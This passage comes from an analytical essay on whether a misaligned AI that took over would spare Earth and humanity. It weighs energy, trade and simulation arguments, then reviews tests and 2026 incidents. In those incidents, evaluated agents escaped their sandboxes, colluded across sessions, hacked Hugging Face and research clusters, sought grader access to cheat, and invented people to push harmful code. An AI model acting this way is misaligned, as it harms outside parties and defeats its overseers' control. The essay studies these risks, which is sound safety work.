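However, a gap that lets all of this light through has to be much larger than that, because the Sun isn't a point. From the Earth it looks like a disc about half a degree wide, and light from every part of the disc has to get past the collectors. Picture a cone with its tip at the Earth and its base on the Sun. At a distance *a* from the Sun, the radius of the cone is

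*r* = *R* × (1 − *a*/*d*),

where *R* is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres, and *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun. Mercury is 0.387 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so a gap there needs a radius of about 427,000 kilometres. Its share of the whole layer is

*r*² / (4*a*²) = 427,000² / (4 × 57,900,000²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

That is 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. Nearly all the light through the gap misses the Earth and spreads over an area about 4.4 million kilometres wide.

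The gap also has to follow the Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance go around the Sun in 88 days, so a fixed gap among them wouldn't stay lined up with the Earth. Each collector could instead turn edge-on while it passed between the Earth and the Sun, which would take at most about six and a half hours.

A simpler rule would keep a whole band clear along the plane of the Earth's orbit. The AI then wouldn't have to track the Earth, but the band would take up a fraction *r*/*a* of the layer, or about 0.7 percent. Every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane, so ordinary collectors would have to turn edge-on twice in each orbit. The AI could instead use mirrors held above and below the band by the pressure of sunlight, but they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre.

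If the gap follows the Earth, the AI could recover most of the loss by placing a second layer of collectors around the beam, at nine tenths of the Earth's distance from the Sun, to catch light that would otherwise miss the Earth. This layer would need its own gap, but the beam is much narrower there, so the loss would fall to about 8 × 10⁻⁸. These collectors would have to weigh only about 3 grams per square metre, so that the pressure of light could offset enough of the Sun's gravity for them to keep pace with the Earth.

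| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A moving gap, with a second layer | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | $13,000 |
| A moving gap in a single layer | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A fixed band in a single layer | 0.74% | $1.25 billion |

A gap in the swarm to let sunlight through would, alone, also leave the Earth far too hot, because the swarm's waste heat would add about as much power as the sunlight. If the Earth absorbed both as well as it absorbs sunlight today, it would take in about 480 watts per square metre, well above the runaway greenhouse limit of about 300.

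To prevent this, the AI could send its waste heat mostly above and below the plane of the planets. Or it could put a reflective shade 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, with a hole to let sunlight through. The shade would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres wide, and its area would be roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's. That is still very little, but the AI would have to take this extra step on purpose.

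Keeping only people alive would take much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so humanity needs about 800 billion watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing the food under lamps might take a hundred times as much, which is still far less than the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. But an AI that chose this option would not need to preserve the forests or the oceans.

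### Matter and delay

An AI that left the Earth alone would also give up the planet's material. The Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets and three millionths of the mass of the solar system, but it has half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. If an AI wanted rock and metal and had no good way to mine Jupiter or the Sun, sparing the Earth would mean giving up half of the most convenient supply.

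If the AI wants to expand to other galaxies, the main drawback of sparing the Earth is probably delay. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment would delay it longer. In a comment under the post, he estimates that growing in space without destroying the Earth would delay the AI by under three years, and probably under one. He estimates that the AI would lose about a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach as a result.

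A rough calculation supports the estimate. Space is expanding, so galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will gradually move out of reach. The limit for a probe that travels at nearly the speed of light is now about 16.5 billion light-years away, and each year of delay brings it about one light-year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay costs a fraction of about

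3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that stayed in the solar system would lose one of the Sun's remaining five billion years.

There are several billion large galaxies within that limit, so in absolute terms a year's delay would put roughly one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars, out of the AI's reach. Whether the AI treats this loss as a tiny fraction or as an entire galaxy depends on its goal.

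The AI's patience also matters. Greenblatt says that a slight concern for people might not save them if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it values. Few agents would be patient enough to lose so little. An AI that discounts the future by more than about 0.0012 percent a year would lose more than a millionth in a month, and at 1 percent a year it would lose more than 800 millionths. But as Greenblatt points out, most impatient AIs would also care less about taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

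### Why the price is higher at the start

These prices assume that the AI already has most of the solar system or will certainly get it. Before it has any industry in space, nearly everything it can use is on the Earth. Let *E* be the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and *S* the solar power that the AI collects in space. The Earth's share of the energy within the AI's reach is then

*E* / (*E* + *S*).

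When *S* is zero, the AI would give up 100 percent of its energy by sparing the Earth. That share falls to 50 percent when the AI collects as much energy in space as the Earth absorbs. It is about 0.1 percent after ten more doublings and about one part in a million after 20. Reaching the full output of the Sun takes about 32 doublings. If the AI's industry in space doubled every year, the share would fall from half to a few ten-billionths in about three decades. But the damage could come in the first few years, when the AI decided whether to build on farmland.

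A very patient AI might ignore its current share and consider only the delay. A commenter under Greenblatt's post suspects the delay would be long, because building with the Earth's material could be much faster than starting on the Moon and moving to Mercury. Greenblatt replies that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month.

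A plan to move 8 billion people into shelters in a month seems optimistic. It means moving about 270 million people a day, about 20 times as many as airlines carry now, and many would presumably refuse to go. An AI with enough machines could do it, but the plan also requires the AI to stop in time. And it wouldn't save the Earth, since the AI moves people into shelters so that it can ruin everything outside them.

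An AI could lose much more by sparing the Earth if it has a competitor. Suppose two equally large AIs double in size every year and eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If one of them waits a year to protect people, it ends up with a third of the resources instead of half. Waiting even a month would reduce its share by about 1.4 percentage points. The two AIs together would lose almost nothing if both waited, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

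Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that going a few days faster hardly increases the total resources available but could give one AI a much larger share. An AI at war might also need land or power stations that people were using.

A new AI also faces the risk that people will build a rival. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than guarding against this. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization of AIs could make people almost harmless with less than a trillionth of its resources. Christiano's claim is plausible for an AI that controls the solar system but not for one with a few data centres.

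### A slight concern for people

Once sparing the Earth takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough. Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up with such a preference. He argues that people care a little about what weaker creatures want and would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. If people are at least a million times kinder than an AI would have to be, it is odd to feel sure that an AI wouldn't be kind enough.

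Christiano gives several reasons for thinking that people aren't unusual in being kind. A mind with many varied preferences is more likely to have at least one that is kind. Natural selection only weakly disfavors a kindness that takes a trillionth of one's resources. Developers also train AI to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward it for treating people well.

*Niceness is unnatural*, a forum post, argues that human niceness depends on many details of how people evolved. A very different mind would differ in those details, and people might not recognize the result as niceness. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument, listing about ten features of human history that made people kind. Christiano replies that if ten separate things push people towards kindness, other minds probably have ten of their own. But he takes seriously that evolution shaped people's kindness before they were very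 clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If the training included enough situations in which kindness was a serious handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear.

Soares replies to Christiano that there are many ways to care about what people want, and most of them wouldn't give people a good future. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive what they asked for. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it isn't clear whether that would involve letting the baby grow up.

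Soares also doubts that people are kind in the sense that Christiano means. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could use the same $5 to help the fish develop until they understood friendship. An AI with a tiny budget for people might similarly spend it on something it liked better than people as they are.

A commenter under Greenblatt's post also objects that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that cares slightly about people might still put every galaxy to the use it likes best. Greenblatt replies that by caring slightly he means being willing to spend about a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be.

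The difference is easier to see with two simple goals. Let *G* be the number of galaxies the AI ends up with, and let *k* be the value it places on sparing the Earth. Sparing the Earth would delay the AI by a year, which would lose it one galaxy in five billion.

- If the AI maximizes *G* + *k*, it spares the Earth only if *k* is greater than 1.
- If it maximizes ln *G* + *k*, it spares the Earth if *k* is greater than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

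With *k* at 0.001, the first AI destroys the Earth, while the second would spare it even if that meant giving up millions of times more. Both could be described as "caring a little". Greenblatt thinks the second kind of concern is fairly natural, noting that most people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critics reply that this may be a human quirk that an advanced AI wouldn't share. Neither side has much evidence about AI on that scale.

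### Why trade doesn't guarantee survival

People often argue that an AI would gain more from trading with us than from killing us. They usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If both want 30 of each and don't trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours. So trade helps Freedonia even though it is faster at both jobs.

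But this compares trade only with leaving the other country alone. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if it could save two by seizing Sylvania's farmland, and it didn't care about the people there, it would do better to seize the land. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that people can earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. People could still have put them to work after cars arrived, but the work often wouldn't have earned enough to cover the cost of hay.

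To be worth feeding, a person would have to do something more useful to the AI than robots powered from the same land could. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land could generate about 160 megawatt-hours a year, or an average of 18 kilowatts, which could run about 36 robots that use 500 watts each. This comparison leaves out the cost of the robots and panels. Some people might be more useful than 36 robots in the early years, while robots were scarce, but it is hard to see how most people could be later.

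Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a more careful case for optimism. In one of his models, an all-powerful AI wants zinc that people produce. It can take everything at once or take a smaller amount in every period, like a tax. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce, so it gets less in later periods. Let *S* be what it gains by taking everything, *s* what it then gets in each later period, and *T* the tax. The AI does better to tax people if

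δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more patient the AI is. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, then δ has to be at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He applies the same reasoning to pollution, which a patient AI would keep low enough for people to go on producing.

The model works only if *s*, the AI's income after removing people, is less than *T*, the tax it could collect from them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc and so would leave the mining to people. But if the AI could build simple machines to mine more zinc from the same land than it collected in tax, *s* would be greater than *T*. With *s* at 50, δ, which measures the AI's patience, would have to be at least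 1.2 for the AI to spare people. That is impossible, so the AI would gain by replacing them however patient it was.

Soares similarly argues that an AI has no reason to keep trading with us once it can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

### Promises, observers and simulations

People might do better to make an agreement with the AI before it has all the power, such as giving it computing resources now in return for a promise to leave the Earth alone later. But nobody could enforce the promise after a takeover, so the AI would keep it only if it valued keeping promises, or if it expected to deal with others who would find out about a broken promise.

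Thompson avoids the problem in his bleakest model by having people produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. The AI can't steal what doesn't exist yet, so it has a reason to pay. This might work as long as the AI wanted something only people could make, but a promise to leave the oceans alone would have to hold long after that stopped being true.

Other proposals rely on parties that the AI may never meet. An AI that expanded through space might find aliens who would reward it if they knew it had spared us. A more speculative proposal is acausal trade, in which two agents who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. People in another part of a very large universe who had kept control of their AI might reward AIs elsewhere for sparing people.

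Simulations could make such rewards more concrete. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict with humanity, then offer resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't be certain that it wasn't in such a test. Suppose that sparing people would cost it a billionth of what it had, and that passing the test would bring it a reward worth a thousandth. It should spare people if it thinks the chance of being in a test is greater than

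10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million.

This assumes the reward would be for sparing people. A commenter under Greenblatt's post points out that an AI would have to consider every being that might be watching, and they could want different things. Some might prefer a perfect copy of humanity in storage to living people. Others might reward something unrelated to us. Greenblatt acknowledges that survivors elsewhere may have better uses for their resources, and that the AI may not accept this kind of reasoning at all.

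Soares finds acausal arguments of this kind unconvincing, but he thinks an AI might plausibly record people's brains and sell the records to aliens. Such a sale would satisfy some buyers even if the AI left no one alive on Earth.

The same problem limits how much scientific curiosity would protect us. An AI might want to study the only biosphere it knew of, but it could record a great deal and then stop. If there are 10 million species and each genome takes up about a gigabyte, all the genomes would fit on a few hundred modern hard drives. Living ecosystems and societies contain far more information than their genomes, so an AI might study them for longer. But its curiosity would protect us only while it was still learning from them, and it might learn faster by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone.

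### How likely is the AI to pay?

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. He describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he explains how he reached his estimates.

He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because somebody would reward it. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or has rivals. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

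0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70.

After allowing for AIs that care more strongly or don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everyone at about 15 percent. His total estimate for extinction from all causes is 25 percent. The rest of that total comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep control, or that want to kill or alter them.

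The result depends mostly on the first number. One reader who accepts Greenblatt's general approach puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the same calculation gives a 12 percent chance that a motive exists and is enough, instead of 70 percent. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent. In the same comment, he put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake at only about 35 percent. Much of his remaining hope therefore depends on trade with distant parties.

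These estimates are for the survival of people, not the Earth. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they live in shelters while the oceans boil outside. He also counts those who agree to let the AI scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. An AI with a very weak motive to keep people alive might choose whichever option uses the fewest resources, so the planet could be lost even in many cases where people survive.

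## Do today's AI systems act this way?

No existing AI could remove the Earth's oxygen or take a planet apart, so tests of today's systems can only provide evidence about the early steps of the argument. Three findings would support the claim: AI systems acquire access, money or computing power that nobody gave them, they do so while pursuing many unrelated goals, and they accept harm to people along the way. The second would be the most direct evidence of instrumental convergence. An AI that takes something because its instructions tell it to is poor evidence of any of this.

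### Answers to written scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper named after Bostrom's example, introduced a set of tests called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 written scenarios are designed to draw out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying or gaining extra privileges on a computer.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used these scenarios to test how much a short addition to the prompt changes the results in models from Qwen3, a family of language models that anyone can download. One addition encouraged the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed, while the other forbade deception, copying and resistance to shutdown. A second AI judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the kind of behaviour the scenarios test for.

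| Version of the larger Qwen3 model | With encouragement | With prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Base (trained only to predict text) | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct (also trained to follow instructions) | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking (also trained to reason at length) | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The 81.7 percent is less alarming than it looks because the models were prompted for something close to the behaviour that the judge was counting. Hoscilowicz gives no results for prompts without an addition, so we can't tell how the models would have answered without one. The answers were also only text, and a model can write that it would copy itself to another server without having to find the server or give anything up.

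A comparison between versions shows that training to follow instructions made the prohibition work much better, but also made the encouragement work better. The training mostly gave whoever writes the prompt more control over the tendency rather than removing it, so someone who wants the AI to misbehave could use that control too.

Hoscilowicz also finds that, among the Instruct and Thinking versions, the larger models misbehaved slightly less than the smaller ones under the prohibition, but the evidence for this is very weak. The large Instruct model misbehaved in 2.8 percent of answers and the small one in 4.2 percent, which correspond to two and three answers out of 71. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences that small.

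### Taking more than the task needs

A better test lets the model act and measures whether it takes more than it needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs. A model could finish each job without any extra access, but extra access might look useful. For example, if a model had to set up secure remote login and also added a key of its own so that it could get back in later, that counted as power-seeking.

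Each model worked through ten jobs in one long conversation, under four versions of the instructions, and repeated all of this ten times, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models. An AI judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40, or 1.4 percent of all jobs. The corrected rate was 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and below 2 percent for every other model, including zero for Grok 4 Fast.

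Even the highest rate may partly reflect mistakes by the model. Gemini could see the names of upcoming jobs, and it often started the next one without being asked, guessing what the job involved. Azarm and colleagues think much of this was confusion rather than an attempt to gain anything.

Two of the instruction versions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. The judge flagged power-seeking in 7 of 700 jobs with only a threat, and in 14 of 700 with neither a threat nor a warning about cheating. If the models cared about survival, we might expect the threat to increase power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by openly going back to fix jobs it had failed earlier. Azarm and colleagues class this as self-preservation, though a conscientious employee might do the same.

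To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and keep going when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, but because these cases were blatant, the test doesn't show whether it catches subtle ones. The human reviewers read only a sample of the jobs the judge had passed, found no mistakes, and assumed there were none in the rest.

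A rate of 1.4 percent would still mean 14,000 cases in a million jobs. The rate also rose with difficulty. Models showed power-seeking in 8.7 percent of jobs that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of jobs that took five or fewer. Gemini's confusion may again explain some of this increase, but hard tasks also played a part in a much more serious incident the same year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

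In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found ways to get online and leave messages for each other, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

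Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, later spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent took part. But of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and could see others taking part, over 90 percent joined in.

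They were after a passing grade. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

- 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 showed a broader interest in passwords, keys or shared computers.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

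The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The 66 agents with a broader interest come closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since access to other people's computers is useful for many purposes. But when the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

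The attack also gained them nothing. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag by cheating. They had read that the scorer would check *how* they found it, so they kept looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have handed in the flag.

These agents behaved much like Bostrom's AI that never stops checking its million paperclips. They had what they needed, couldn't be certain that it would count, and went on taking other people's resources. But Bostrom's AI acts on a minute chance of failure, whereas the agents had read a paper that gave them good reason to expect failure. Sienicki and Sienicki's point that a resource may turn out to be irrelevant applies here too, but only in hindsight, because an agent acts on what it believes a resource is worth rather than what it is actually worth.

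### Did the agents know, and did they care?

Agents often noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, Wijk and colleagues reported in late August. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This doesn't fit early reports, which suggested that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in July that they may not even have thought of it as cheating. The article also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right about that.

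Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen access. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

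So these agents accepted harm to others for the sake of a test score. They didn't need to dislike Hugging Face, and nothing suggests they did.

The acquisitions have another possible explanation besides instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help what they called the "collective". Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. An agent that wanted only a good score for itself wouldn't do that. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and the readiness to help other agents may have a similar origin.

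Training may also have encouraged the cheating. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this. An agent may repeat what earned a reward before without working out afresh that resources are useful. This distinction matters for predictions because a habit learned on computer tasks might never extend to mining or factories, while a general ability to see what would help could extend to anything.

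There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This further weakens the evidence, because agents running the same model had made up about 5 percent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

### A second set of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

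| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21 percent of the runs for Mythos 5, but it isn't the model's general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused what it had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

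AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters for cybersecurity. It also admits that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

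Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers, including AISI, had found more attempts to compromise outside systems during July. All of them came from cybersecurity evaluations, where the task is to break into systems, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent with an unrelated goal, such as designing a bridge or running a farm, would do the same.

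### From passwords to planets

The agents took passwords, data and the use of other people's computers. The published accounts describe no attempt to get land, energy or machinery, and no goal beyond the evaluation.

One of the most active coordinators at OpenAI provides some evidence that the acquisitions depended on the task. It sent other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's computers and the programs they were supposed to attack. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing those computers. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had no reason to stop, since it still had the same access. But the coordinator's record ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

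We can't conclude that the agents would have been satisfied at some point, because something else ended their activity each time. A large share of them stopped abruptly on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting the tests down.

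Some agents whose runs were about to end passed their notes to others with more time left, and one set of agents continued projects that another had begun. This falls well short of having a long-term goal, but it means that a project can last longer than any agent working on it.

The Decoder reports that METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants inquiries like this to determine whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that excluded that question. It is the most important question for the claim about oxygen and planets, and answering it requires an experiment, because records of what agents did can't establish what they would do with more power.

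### What a fair test would need

Suppose an AI runs a simulated workshop that has to make 1,000 parts and needs ten machines to do it. Another 990 machines are available, some idle and others belonging to neighbours who need them. The AI has no instructions about acquiring more.

An AI that takes twelve machines may just be keeping a safety margin. To find out, researchers could repeat the test with ten times as many spare machines. If the AI still takes twelve, its need is limited. If it takes more whenever more are available, it behaves as if its need had no limit. Researchers could then require the AI to give something up for each machine, to see how much it would give up, and compare the number of machines it leaves idle with the number its neighbours need.

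The AI should also face no threat to its survival when the test begins. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, classifies an attack as self-preservation if the attacker would otherwise starve, and as power-seeking if it already has enough to live on. It is hard to tell these motives apart in an experiment that threatens to shut the AI down.

The same test would have to work with many goals, including some that have nothing to do with computers. An instruction to make as many parts as possible would need separate treatment, because an AI could read it as permission to take everything. The result would still be useful, since companies will give AI systems instructions like that, but it would show how the AI interprets an order rather than what it would seek unasked. The test should also run much longer than current ones. Azarm and colleagues allowed at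 most 25 turns for each job, and they suggest tests lasting days or weeks, so that an early gain in control has time to become useful.

A model that detects that the workshop is a test might behave better than usual, or it might take the neighbours' machines because the neighbours aren't real.

Scale is a harder problem, because a small test can miss an aim that would outweigh the others at a larger scale. The AI described earlier, with 99 modest aims and one weak open-ended aim, would sacrifice all 99 for a million machines. But the test has only 990 spare machines. At a thousandth of a point each, they are worth 0.99 points to the AI, slightly less than any one of its other aims, so it would pass. Researchers could put a million machines in the simulation, or a whole solar system, but the more they offer, the easier it is for the AI to tell that the situation isn't real.
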